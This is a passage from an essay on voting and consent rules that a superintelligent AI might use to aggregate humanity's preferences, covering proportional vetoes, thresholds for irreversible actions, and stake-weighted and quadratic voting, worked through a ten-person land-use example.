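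Moulin proved that these vetoes always leave at least one option, and that guaranteeing groups any larger veto would sometimes block every option. For example, if two halves of a population rank ten options in opposite orders and each half can block its worst six, no option is left.

Kondratev and Ianovski (2024) prove in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* that a rule that respects these vetoes can't also choose the majority's favourite every time. They think the right principle depends on the decision. A president needs majority support to govern, but if two of five countries find a voluntary environmental treaty intolerable, they will leave the negotiations. A superintelligence could make leaving impossible, which would remove the practical reason for protecting the two countries, but the moral reason would remain.

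### Which options have society's consent

Moulin's rule lets people veto options they would accept. Suppose the ten people choose between A, B, C and doing nothing. M has ⌈2.4⌉ − 1 = 2 vetoes, so it blocks its two lowest choices, C and doing nothing, even though it would have gained from C. N has one veto and blocks A, which leaves B.

That is reasonable for picking a winner. Dong and colleagues want to know which options are acceptable, and they give three reasons for a society to withhold consent from an option:

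- Too few people approve of it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a cohesive minority.
- A decisively better option exists, such as one that everyone approves.

A fixed approval threshold deals with low support. The Disapproval Veto Core is proposed to protect minorities. Under this rule, a group S out of n people blocks an option if every member disapproves of it and they all rank the same set of other options above it, where that set makes up more than 1 − |S|/n of all options. An option has consent if no group blocks it.

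The table applies this to the ten-person example, where people approve whatever is no worse for them than doing nothing.

| Option | Who disapproves | Share of options they prefer | Share needed to block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nobody | | | Consent |
| A | N (3 people) | 0.75 | More than 0.7 | Blocked |
| B | H (1 person) | 0.75 | More than 0.9 | Consent |
| C | Nobody | | | Consent |

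N is just large enough to protect its land, while H has to live with the noise if the AI chooses B.

Adding the third reason would change this. Everyone approves C, so B, which H dislikes, would lose consent. If people approve whatever is no worse than the default, they always approve the default itself. Any option with a single objector then has a unanimously approved rival, so the rule would become equivalent to the unanimity rule. To avoid this, designers must drop the third reason or set a different standard for approval, under which people could, for example, disapprove of doing nothing during a drought.

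### Giving larger groups extra power

Under the Disapproval Veto Core, an option can count as having consent even if hardly anyone approves of it, if its opponents can't agree on what would be better. Doubling everyone's vetoes would let any majority block whatever it disapproves of, but it would also double the power of very small groups.

Dong and colleagues prefer what they call the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares a group with the number of people who approve the option instead of with the whole population. A group of disapproving people blocks an option if

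(size of the group) ÷ (number who approve the option) > 1 − (share of options that all its members prefer).

For A, this gives 3/7 = 0.43, which is more than 0.25, so N still blocks it. For B, it gives 1/9 = 0.11, so H still can't block it. The next table shows the share of options a group can be sure of blocking, even if everyone else approves every option.

| Group's share of the population | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-weighted version | Doubled vetoes |
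|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 45% | 45% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Small groups get about their proportional share, and a group's power rises steeply as it approaches a majority.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five sets of preferences:

- CoVal: 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark some as unacceptable.
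- Synthetic: 600 computer-generated elections with 50 voters and five options.
- Political: nine elections, using surveys of voters.
- Kidney: 60 cases built from 301 people's views on who should receive a kidney, with 100 imaginary patients as the options.
- Moral Machine: 60 cases about how self-driving cars should behave in a crash, with 137 countries as the voters and 100 random policies as the options.

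The table counts the cases in which a rule gave consent to at least one option that it arguably shouldn't have.

| Dataset | Majority approval accepted an option that a minority could block | Disapproval Veto Core accepted an option that under half approved |
|---|---|---|
| CoVal (319) | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic (600) | 115 | 347 |
| Political (9) | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney (60) | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine (60) | 0 | 60 |

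The approval-weighted version made neither mistake in any case. All three rules often accepted less popular answers alongside decisively better ones. In the 175 CoVal cases where at least one answer had everyone's approval, majority approval did this 150 times, the Disapproval Veto Core 154 times and the approval-weighted version 132 times. Adding a final round of pairwise majority comparisons to the approval-weighted version removed all three kinds of mistake.

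Under doubled vetoes, 56 of the 60 kidney cases had an option with consent that would have lost it if some of its opponents had stayed away. This happens because opponents who disagree with one another about the alternatives enlarge the population without enlarging any blocking group. The approval-weighted version avoids this flaw because it counts only an option's supporters.

The tests show that these mistakes can happen without bizarre preferences, but they give little evidence of how often humanity would face them, because random policies and imaginary patients are a poor guide to the options a superintelligence would offer. Many voters in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, so Dong and colleagues had to treat all the other candidates as tied, which makes vetoes harder to use.

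### Who writes the list of options

A group can veto a share of the options, so its power depends on which other options are listed. Kondratev and Ianovski give an example with five voters and six options, in which only one option survives the vetoes. Adding a seventh option that everyone ranks last lets two more survive, because each voter's single veto now covers only that seventh option.

N would lose its land to the same trick. Suppose the AI adds a proposal Z that would hurt everyone more than A hurts N. N now prefers three of the five options to A, which is 60% and no longer enough to block A, so A gains consent under the Disapproval Veto Core. The approval-weighted version still blocks A after one such decoy but not after two.

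Deleting options that everyone likes less than some other option would remove Z. But a second version of A that clears the land by a slightly different route would have the same effect as Z, and it would stay on the list because M likes it nearly as much as A. Adding similar options can also help an objector. With seven more versions of C on the list, H would prefer ten of the eleven options to B and could block B without help.

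This is a serious problem if a superintelligence writes the proposals. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) suggests fixing a source of options in advance and weighting each option by how often the source produces it. Suppose a language model summarises a debate neutrally 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Any group larger than 1% of the people can then block the insults. The voting method in the Habermas Machine ignores duplicates, so a slight majority that preferred the insult could make it win if voters saw the neutral summaries as interchangeable.

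People would then need to agree on the source. Chooi and colleagues suggest that the model could answer as a randomly chosen person would. In the ten-person example, if everyone's favourite went on the list, A would have 60% of the weight, B 30% and C 10%. N would prefer only 40% of the list to A, so it couldn't block A. If M's members proposed different ways to use the land, N could block the half it liked least and would have to accept one of the others, or B or C. So a source that mirrors the population gives a solid majority back much of its power.

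### Scattered minorities and single people

Minorities are rarely united. Suppose one member of N would lose even more from C than from A. N's three members would then agree only that doing nothing and B are better than A. Those are two of the four options, so the three couldn't block A, although all of them would still lose their land.

Disagreement within a group matters less when there are many options. Each option on which the members disagree removes one option from the set they all prefer, so with a thousand options a group can tolerate many such disagreements. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) prove a similar result for rules that rank all the options. A group that almost agrees on its favourites loses at most one guaranteed place for each outside option that spoils the agreement, and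 no rule can always guarantee a smaller loss.

Small groups also need a long list of options to have any veto power. According to *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), Moulin's rule guarantees each voter slightly less than m/n vetoes, where m is the number of options and n is the number of voters. With four options, a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, couldn't block anything, even a plan to enslave them. With a thousand options, a group needs more than 8.3 million people to block one. A language community of 5,000 people would need a list of more than 1.6 million options to block one.

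Sampling people's opinions would make this worse. Chooi and colleagues describe a method that draws options and people at random and has each person strike out the remaining option they like least. The number of people needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. By their formula, it takes about 53,000 options and as many answers to be 99% sure that every group's power is within five percentage points of its proportional share. But groups smaller than 5% of the population, or 415 million people, would have no guarantee. Extending the guarantee to groups of one in a million would take about 300 trillion answers. An AI that already knew everyone's wishes wouldn't need to sample.

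If there are more options than people, a single person can block an option, and the problems of the individual veto return. With ten people, an example from Dong and colleagues has eleven options. Nine people approve each of the first ten options, and the remaining person, a different one each time, ranks it last. Nobody approves the eleventh, but nobody ranks it last. Each person blocks the option they rank last, so Moulin's rule selects the eleventh. The approval-weighted version blocks the eleventh too, so no option remains.

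A proportional veto can't replace the limited veto over a person's own body and home. It suits choices that affect everyone, where large groups disagree and no single person has a special claim.

### Minority protection and average satisfaction

In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study a family of rules that runs from strong majority influence to Moulin's rule. Each person gives one point to each of their k favourite options and then casts k vetoes. Each veto takes a point from the option that person likes least among those still in play, and an option with no points left drops out when someone vetoes it. When k equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the options that survive Moulin's vetoes.

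Kizilkaya and Kempe measure dissatisfaction as the distance between a person and an option. The rule uses only rankings, and many sets of distances can produce the same rankings, so it can miss the option with the lowest total distance. They prove that with m options the winner's total can be up to 2 × min(k + 1, m) − 1 times the lowest possible. The table gives this limit for four options and the result for the ten-person example, assuming that H ranks doing nothing above A.

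| k | Size of group that can always block its last choice | Worst-case total dissatisfaction, compared with the best option | Winner in the ten-person example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1/2 | 3 times | A |
| 2 | More than 1/3 | 5 times | A or B, depending on the order of vetoes |
| 3 | More than 1/4 | 7 times | B |
| 4 | More than 1/4 | 7 times | B |

In the worst case for k = 4, four people each rank a different option last. Blocking an option takes more than a quarter of the group, so nobody can block anything and any option can win. Three of the people might be almost perfectly happy with the same option, which the fourth dislikes only slightly more than the other options. The group's total dissatisfaction with that option could be about 1, while its total dissatisfaction with the winner is 7.

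This drawback is only a worst case. In the ten-person example, more protection helps on average, since B has a total value of 35 and A has −30. But Kizilkaya and Kempe find that the most dissatisfied person's distance from the winner is at most three times the lowest achievable for every value of k. By that measure, giving minorities more vetoes doesn't improve the guarantee for the worst-off person.

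## Requiring more consensus for irreversible actions

A proportional veto gives a group as much power to block a reversible action, such as running a noisy machine, as an irreversible one, such as clearing a burial ground. Many people would want an AI to seek broader agreement before doing something it can't undo. One way to do this is to require more support for an action the harder it is to reverse.

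### Making no easier than yes

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), contains a similar rule. The AI would need more consensus to steer humanity into a narrow set of futures than to keep humanity out of one. It would also be easier for people's wishes to cancel an agreement than to create one.

His reason is that estimates of what people would want become less reliable the further the AI extrapolates. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant, wiser selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the estimate is wrong, very little has been lost by sparing the cheesecakes.

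Steering into a narrow future usually closes off many others, so narrowness and irreversibility overlap, but some narrow futures are reversible. An AI could make everyone eat cheesecake for a month and then stop. Preventing something can also be permanent, as when an AI stops a scholar from recording a language whose last speaker is dying.

Yudkowsky reconsidered in the same paper. He decided that rules about degrees of consensus belonged to a good world to live in, which he had confused with a good starting procedure. In a starting procedure, they might make it too hard for people to move far from the programmers' first design. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He now wanted people to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely if they agreed strongly enough.

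Any rule that requires more consensus for less reversible actions can lock in a badly chosen threshold. Suppose irreversible actions need the support of nine-tenths of humanity. Lowering that requirement must also take nine-tenths, since otherwise a bare majority could lower it and then do something irreversible. Just over a tenth of humanity could then keep the requirement for ever, even if the designers had guessed at the number.

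### The value of waiting

People may learn something if they wait, which is one argument for caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this argument to land that developers could build on but never restore to wilderness. Economists call the benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain and have a chance to learn more.

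Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and waiting a year loses 1 but reveals which value is correct.

| What the AI does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts now and can't undo it | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Waits a year, then acts only if the action is good | +9 | −1 | 5 |
| Acts now and can undo it at a cost of 1 | +10 | −1 | 5.6 |

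If the action is irreversible, waiting is better by 3. If the AI can undo it at a loss of 1, acting at once is better, because the AI loses less by learning from a trial than by studying the action first. The two are equally good when the loss from undoing it is 2.5, so the case for waiting grows with that loss, as a sliding scale requires.

The case for waiting also depends on how much people learn. If a year's study gave the right answer only 70% of the time, waiting would be worth 2, the same as acting at once. The AI should act immediately if the study were less accurate than that, or if it were perfect but the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4.

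This argument supports delay, but not a higher threshold. If all ten people in the example faced these odds and shared the same interests, they would all vote to wait, so majority rule would be enough to delay the action. A nine-tenths requirement doesn't give voters any more information, and nine people who know too little can approve an action as hastily as six can. The requirement would also still apply after the year had passed, even if the news was good.

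Waiting doesn't protect N from proposal A either, because neither group would learn anything from a year's study. The members of N already know they would each lose 30, and the members of M know they would each gain 10. A narrow vote can be a sign that the evidence is unclear, and a high threshold then stops people from acting on weak evidence. But the AI could respond more directly by looking for better evidence.

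### Why losers accept a vote

The second argument is that an outvoted minority has less reason to accept a decision that can't be reversed. In *The Limits of Legitimation*, the sociologist Georg Vobruba (2006) says one condition for a minority to accept a decision instead of breaking away is that it can expect to reverse the decision if it later becomes the majority.

Suppose a decision harms each loser by 5 units a year while it stands, and each year the losers have a one-in-four chance of winning over enough people to reverse it. On average it stands for four years and harms each of them by 20 units. If nobody can ever reverse it, it harms a loser with 50 years to live by 250 units.

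Repealing a decision doesn't always reverse its effects. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, gives the example of a country that votes to give up nuclear power but still has to store the waste safely for ten thousand years. Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", and points out that this means little unless people can reverse the consequences as well as the law.

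This argument supports a higher threshold. If losers can't hope to win later, broad agreement at least leaves fewer of them. It also makes a temporary majority less likely to bind everyone who comes after it. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, irreversibility raises the external cost of a decision and therefore the best threshold. Vobruba wanted the European Union to decide basic questions about further integration by qualified majority (a supermajority) and to give members a right to leave.

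But Vobruba's argument is about what prevents a minority from leaving, and a superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from leaving. Vobruba says that a minority that gives in because it can neither leave nor usefully resist has been subjugated and hasn't really accepted the decision. An AI that could enforce any result wouldn't need the losers' acceptance to keep the peace. The remaining argument for a higher threshold is that, in fairness, overruling someone for ever needs more justification than overruling them until the next vote. A high threshold doesn't fully meet that concern, because a nine-tenths rule still allows a tenth of people to be overruled for ever. They need a way out more than a higher threshold.

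### A threshold of 64%

Neither argument determines how high the threshold should be. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff derived a number while working on the instability of voting. Only a unanimity requirement always prevents voting cycles. Suppose ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, but each starts from a different option. Then nine of the ten prefer the first option to the second, nine prefer the second to the third, and so on, until nine prefer the tenth to the first.

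Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, prove that the mean voter's favourite position, which is the average of everyone's favourites, can't lose under a 64% rule if opinions meet certain conditions. The conditions are simpler in their 1988 version of the theorem. Options are points in a space, and each person prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite. The favourites must also form a single cluster, in which the density of people halfway between any two positions is at least the average of the densities at those positions. The 1991 version covers more distributions, including bell curves.

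For example, suppose that people's favourites fill a triangle evenly and the group is at the triangle's centre of gravity. Someone proposes a small step towards one side. Everyone on that side of a line through the centre prefers the step, and they occupy five-ninths of the triangle, or 55.6%. No other direction wins more votes. With d dimensions, the largest share that can favour leaving the centre is

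1 − (d/(d + 1))^d,

which is 50% for one dimension, 57.8% for three and 61.4% for ten. It never exceeds 63.2%, however many dimensions there are, so 64% is always enough.

This means that a superintelligence choosing the agenda couldn't lead people away from the centre through a series of votes and then make the last step permanent. The theorem doesn't ensure that people reach the centre, since a group that starts near it may lack the 64% majority it needs to move there.

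The conditions also exclude a population divided into separate camps. If three equal blocs sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, any two of them prefer the midpoint between them to the triangle's centre, and together they have 66.7% of the votes. Religious and national divisions make humanity look more like this than like a single cluster.

The result can also depend on how the AI counts people who are indifferent. In the ten-person example, six of the ten people support A, which falls short of 64%. But H is indifferent, and if the AI leaves H out, A has six votes out of nine, or 66.7%, and N loses its land.

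### The bias towards the default

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules favour the status quo and weight people's judgements unequally. Under a nine-tenths rule, one opponent cancels out nine supporters. In 2005, British Columbians voted on a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had proposed after months of study. It won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but failed because it needed 60% overall.

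Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules first arose to replace unanimity, for example in papal elections, and are badly suited to correcting majority rule. A supermajority threshold protects any minority large enough to block a decision, which may be a powerful one resisting redistribution, while a vulnerable minority may be too small to benefit. She accepts a bias towards the default in a few cases, such as juries and a limited set of civil and political rights.

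*More on Supermajority Rules*, an article in the online magazine *Law & Liberty*, uses May's theorem to answer the objection that supermajority rules give voters unequal weight. It points out that these rules treat every voter identically, and that the condition in dispute is neutrality between outcomes. This answer is good if different people want change at different times, but weaker if the same people always need the change, as patients do when a cure is awaiting approval.

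In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg* (Bullock and Long, 2024), Schwartzberg suggests alternatives. A majority might have to wait before its decision took effect, or win several votes in succession. A small group could have a veto over a few matters that are vital to it, as an Indigenous people might over its water. She also mentions setting different thresholds for more and less essential parts of a constitution, which would be a sliding scale.

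The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that these delays also favour the status quo. They do, but only temporarily. A steady 55% majority eventually gets its way if it must win two votes ten years apart, but it never does if the threshold is 60%.

Successive votes are particularly useful for irreversible actions, because with a single vote anyone who can keep asking needs to win only once. Vobruba complains that the European Union works this way, treating a vote against further integration as provisional and a vote in favour as final. If a proposal has a 5% chance of passing at each attempt, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. If each success also needs confirmation in a second vote with the same odds, the chance falls to about 5%.

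A second vote also gives the losers another chance to persuade people before an irreversible action, since they can't reverse it afterwards. So delay answers part of the second argument too. But delay doesn't help a permanent minority. M will still have six members in ten years, so N needs a high threshold or a veto of its own.

### The cost of delay

The argument for waiting assumes that people can still act later, but some will die first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that no option is risk-free. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

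In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now, with a probability x that it kills everyone at once, raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%. When Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress shortens it because waiting achieves little. He suggests moving quickly to the point where the system is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

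Raising the threshold for action can itself have irreversible results. If the calculation in the table above uses lives in place of points, a ten-year wait would mean about 200 million preventable deaths, at the rate of more than 50,000 a day mentioned earlier. A fair scale would have to compare the irreversible effects of acting with those of waiting.

Bostrom's figures are a poor guide to what people would agree to. At x = 96%, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but everyone almost certainly dies. The model also counts only people alive now, so it puts no value on the generations that extinction would prevent. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant defends this stance only as a possible part of a more complete view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing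 ahead and calls that position abhorrent.

Much of the harm from delay also disappears once the AI is running, because it could offer most medicine to one patient at a time. Humanity doesn't need to vote on a cure that each person can take or refuse, whatever the voting threshold. The conflict is greatest for actions that affect everyone at once, such as releasing a mosquito that ends malaria, and for the launch of the superintelligence itself.

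### Three actions on one scale

The table sketches how an AI might combine delay, a threshold and a way out. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Action | What is hard to undo | Support needed | Votes | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs the buses in willing cities for five years | Very little | More than half of each city's residents | One | Residents can end the trial by majority vote at any time |
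| Settling Mars | Microbes from Earth could spread and destroy any native life | Two-thirds of humanity | Two, ten years apart | Nobody has to go, and settlers can return |
| Altering the human germline, the genes that people pass on to their children | Changes spread through later generations | Nine-tenths of humanity | Two, 25 years apart | Families can refuse |

Delay would do more harm in one of the last two cases than in the other. Waiting ten years to settle Mars would harm hardly anyone, but about half a million babies a year are born with sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, so a 25-year delay would affect more than 12 million of them. However, the AI might be able to cure those children after birth by changing only their blood cells, and they would not pass on that change. People lose much less by waiting for an irreversible action when they have a reversible substitute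 like this.

Opting out of germline changes is also less secure. A family can refuse a change for its own children, but the grandchildren may inherit it from their other parent. After enough generations, few people might be without it.

### Who rates reversibility

In the ten-person example, the result depends almost entirely on whether the AI rates A as irreversible. If it does and requires nine votes, A fails, while B passes with exactly nine even if it is also rated irreversible. If the AI rates A as reversible, a simple majority is enough and N loses its land. M will argue that A is reversible because the land can be replanted, and N will object that nobody can put back the graves.

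If a majority decides whether an action is reversible, M can use the same six votes to rate A as reversible and to pass it. If any one person can have an action rated as irreversible, someone who dislikes the buses can object that drivers will lose their skills, and almost every action will need nine-tenths of the votes. If the AI decides, it chooses how many votes its own actions need.

Which actions are irreversible also depends on the AI's abilities. Andrae distinguishes strictly irreversible actions from those that people could reverse only at a prohibitive cost, and notes that future science might revive an extinct species. A superintelligence could reverse many actions that are now strictly irreversible. It might remove an inserted gene from every descendant, but it couldn't change the lives people had already lived with it.

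It might be better to presume that actions are irreversible unless the AI shows otherwise. To show that it can restore N's land, the AI could clear one field, restore it, and ask the members of N whether they have back what they lost. This would reveal the problem with the graves after only one field had been cleared. Such a trial wouldn't work for actions whose effects appear only at full scale, such as releasing a gene that spreads through the whole population.

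A successful trial can also change what people want. Suppose a genetic change makes people more easily contented. After 25 years, those who have it may vote to keep it because they are content with nearly everything. An AI could reverse the change, but nobody would ask it to. As a safeguard, people could write down before a trial which results would make them end it, and people outside the trial could judge whether those results have occurred.

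An action can also become irreversible gradually. Suppose the AI takes over surgery, and the loss from going back to human surgeons starts at zero and rises by 0.5 a year as they retire. Each annual renewal adds little, but after five years the loss reaches 2.5, the level at which waiting would have been as good as starting. If the AI rated only the next year's step, it would never need more than a simple majority. To avoid this, it would have to rate the whole course of action at the start and tell people in which year they would lose the option of going back.

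## Weighing votes by intensity or by stakes

A sliding scale of thresholds still gives everyone one vote, so N keeps its land only if the AI rates A as irreversible. Another approach gives more votes to people with more to gain or lose. In the ten-person example, A then fails by 90 to 60. If people vote this way on every pair of options, B wins because it has the largest total, 35.

Intensity is how much a person cares about a decision, and stakes are how much it affects that person's life. Bob, the man in Cederborg's example who wants the AI to punish heretics, cares fiercely about how strangers live, though nothing in his own daily life depends on it. A woman who lives below a dam and doesn't know it is cracked has a large stake in a plan to repair it but no feelings about the plan.

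Telling her about the dam would make her intensity match her stakes, but telling Bob more facts might change nothing. An AI that weighted votes by intensity would give Bob many votes on how it treats heretics, unless it ignored nosy preferences. Weighting by stakes would give him none.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They measure stakes by how well a person's life goes, not only by money, and they don't think strong feelings alone should give anyone extra power. Some existing practices fit the principle. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and towns settle local matters without consulting outsiders. Giving each citizen one vote makes sense in national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

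The principle also leads to something like the limited veto. If a woman is the only person with a stake in what she believes or where she lives, she should have all the power over it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that democracy and individual rights express the same ideal.

Their theorem gives each person as many votes on a pair of options as the choice makes a difference to them, and assumes that they vote for whichever is better for them. An option then wins if its supporters gain more than its opponents lose, which is the same as having the higher total benefit. Since options can always be ranked by their totals, these votes can't run in a circle. In the ten-person example, B beats A by 102 to 37, C by 9 to 2 and the default by 36 to 1. The AI has to work out the weights afresh for each pair, since a member of N has 34 votes between A and B but only one between B and C.

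The theorem also allows extra weight for people who are badly off. Suppose all ten people start with a well-being of 100, and the AI counts changes in the logarithm of well-being, so that a given loss matters more the less a person has. N's votes against A then outweigh M's by nearly two to one instead of three to two.

Weighting votes would stop Cederborg's 51%, who only mildly want the other 49% hurt, from getting their way. It does less to protect a very small minority. If some convenience were worth a billionth of a life to each of the 8.3 billion people on Earth, they could outvote eight people who would die as a result. Giving extra weight to the worst-off makes this less likely, but unless that weight is infinite, enough tiny gains can still outweigh the deaths.

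### Who measures the stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a theory of justice to define people's interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that people disagree about justice, and that weighting votes by one theory settles the dispute before anyone votes. They also describe a possible loop in which a poor voter gets extra votes, uses them to elect a candidate whose policies make the voter poorer, and so gets even more votes for the same candidate next time.

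Another of their objections is weaker. They say that someone a decision barely affects could outvote someone it affects hugely, if the first person has less than justice requires. But in the theorem, a person's votes depend on how much the two options differ for them. Someone with little at stake gets few votes, however poor they are, unless the extra weight for the worst-off is extreme.

Angell and Huseby would weight votes by how much a decision affects people's ability to shape their own lives. They consider the objection that a billionaire with investments everywhere might seem to have a stake in everything, and reply that a small group about to lose a site central to its traditional way of life may have more at stake, whatever the sums of money involved. They accept that collecting the information needed to set the weights might be very difficult and intrude on people's privacy.

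A superintelligence could collect this information, but it would then control the result. If it put N's loss from A at 19 each instead of 30, A would pass by 60 to 57, and few people would be able to check the figure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should still vote once the stakes are known, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which side they are on. A superintelligence would usually know that too. It would then learn nothing from a vote, and the weighted majority would be its own estimate of what is best overall.

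### Quadratic voting

People can reveal how much they care by buying votes. In quadratic voting, v votes cost v² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. People keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them.

When v votes cost v² credits and people can buy fractions of a vote, someone who already has v votes pays 2v credits per vote for a little more. Someone to whom each vote is worth n credits therefore stops at n/2 votes, as *Quadratic Voting* (2018) explains, so a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. Other pricing rules don't make votes proportional to how much people care. At a flat price, people would buy either no votes or as many as they could afford. If v votes cost v³ credits, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many.

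Suppose each member of M buys one vote for A, at a cost of 1 credit. Each member of N has three times as much to lose and buys three votes against it, for a total of 9 credits. A fails by nine votes to six, the same ratio as 90 to 60, and nobody has had to measure anyone's feelings.

People buy votes for the chance of changing the result, and this reasoning assumes that an extra vote has the same chance of doing so whoever buys it. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that this is only approximately true. When one side is clearly ahead, most people buy a tiny fraction of a vote, so one very intense opponent can buy enough votes to overturn the result. They also prove that the chance of such a person existing falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters, and that the expected loss from wrong decisions falls towards zero as that number grows. Their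 proof assumes that there is a limit to how much anyone cares and that people's values are independent. Because the guarantee depends on having many voters, it offers little assurance to a group of ten.

Wealth distorts the result if people pay for votes with money. Someone who values a dollar a hundredth as much will buy a hundred times as many votes for the same strength of feeling. Weyl prefers to give people credits that they can spend only on votes. If everyone gets the same number, wealth no longer matters, but the credits measure only how much someone cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot.

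Suppose everyone has 100 credits and N's members spend all of theirs against A. They get ten votes each, or 30 in total. M wins if its members spend just over 25 credits each, so N keeps its land only if M's members care enough about other issues to save their credits for them. M can also submit ten versions of A. N then has to spread its credits over all ten, which leaves its members with about three votes each per version, and M can pass one version by spending just over 2.5 credits per member.

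Collusion is harder to prevent. One person gets three votes for nine credits, but nine people who spend one credit each get nine votes in total. The online discussion *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* uses "collusion" for any such way of spreading votes over several people to avoid the rising price. One participant asks how this differs from ordinary politics, such as the Teamsters union backing the US civil rights movement. Another points out that if people can sell their votes, the system becomes one dollar, one vote.

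In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) calculates that a group of six acting as one buys six times as many votes as its members would separately, because each member counts the benefit to all the others. If both groups in the example do this, and an extra vote remains as likely to change the outcome, each member of M buys six votes and each member of N buys nine, so A passes by 36 to 27. A group's votes grow with the square of its size, and *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* raises the concern that this advantage never levels off.

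Weyl estimates that in a vote the size of California's, three to seven colluders could distort the result if they had the most extreme preferences and nobody expected them to collude. But each colluder is tempted to let the others pay, and in one of Weyl's calculations this raises the number needed to nearly 100. An AI that negotiated on each person's behalf could remove this temptation by enforcing the agreement.

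### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella studies a simpler scheme. Each person has one regular vote on each of several proposals, plus one or more bonus votes to add to any of them. Suppose the ten people have two bonus votes each. If N's members cast all of theirs against A, they have nine votes to M's six. M can still win by casting four of its twelve bonus votes for A, so N is safe only if M's members would rather use them on other proposals.

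Laboratory experiments fit this pattern. In theory, minorities win only when they care a lot and the majority cares little, and *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) found that they won about as often as predicted. In an experiment by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, people didn't play the best strategy, but they cast more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them, and the group did nearly as well as if everyone had played perfectly.

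Results based on real preferences are less clear-cut. For *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (2010), Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues asked voters in Columbia University's 2006 student elections how much each contest mattered to them and where they would use a bonus vote. They then used 778 answers to simulate many elections with bonus votes. Where the minority's preferences were especially intense, it won at least one contest 15–30% of the time, and in 85–95% of those cases the students as a whole were better off.

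Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared bonus votes with quadratic voting, using 647 Californians and four proposals drafted for the state's 2016 ballot. Everyone divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each mattered to them. Half then got one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2.

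Neither scheme changed any result. The closest proposal, which would have made police report undocumented immigrants, failed by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half. In the table, 0% of the possible gain means doing no better than a coin toss, and 100% means that the side with more points wins every proposal.

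| Result in the simulations | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| A minority won at least one proposal | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain | 85% | 98% |
| Share under majority rule, same people | 71% | 94% |
| Minority wins that left people worse off overall | 11% | 31% |

The improvements over majority rule weren't statistically significant. Also, 40% of people chose the single heavy vote, when in theory only 24% should have. Everyone had 100 points, so the comparison treats all 647 people as caring equally in total.

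### An AI that reads intensity

A superintelligence might not need to sell votes, because it could estimate how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky thinks that under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60%. If the AI added up the strength of everyone's preferences, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much per person to prevail. Yudkowsky's example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. If muddle halved the weight of the 60%, the 10% would need to care only more than three times as much.

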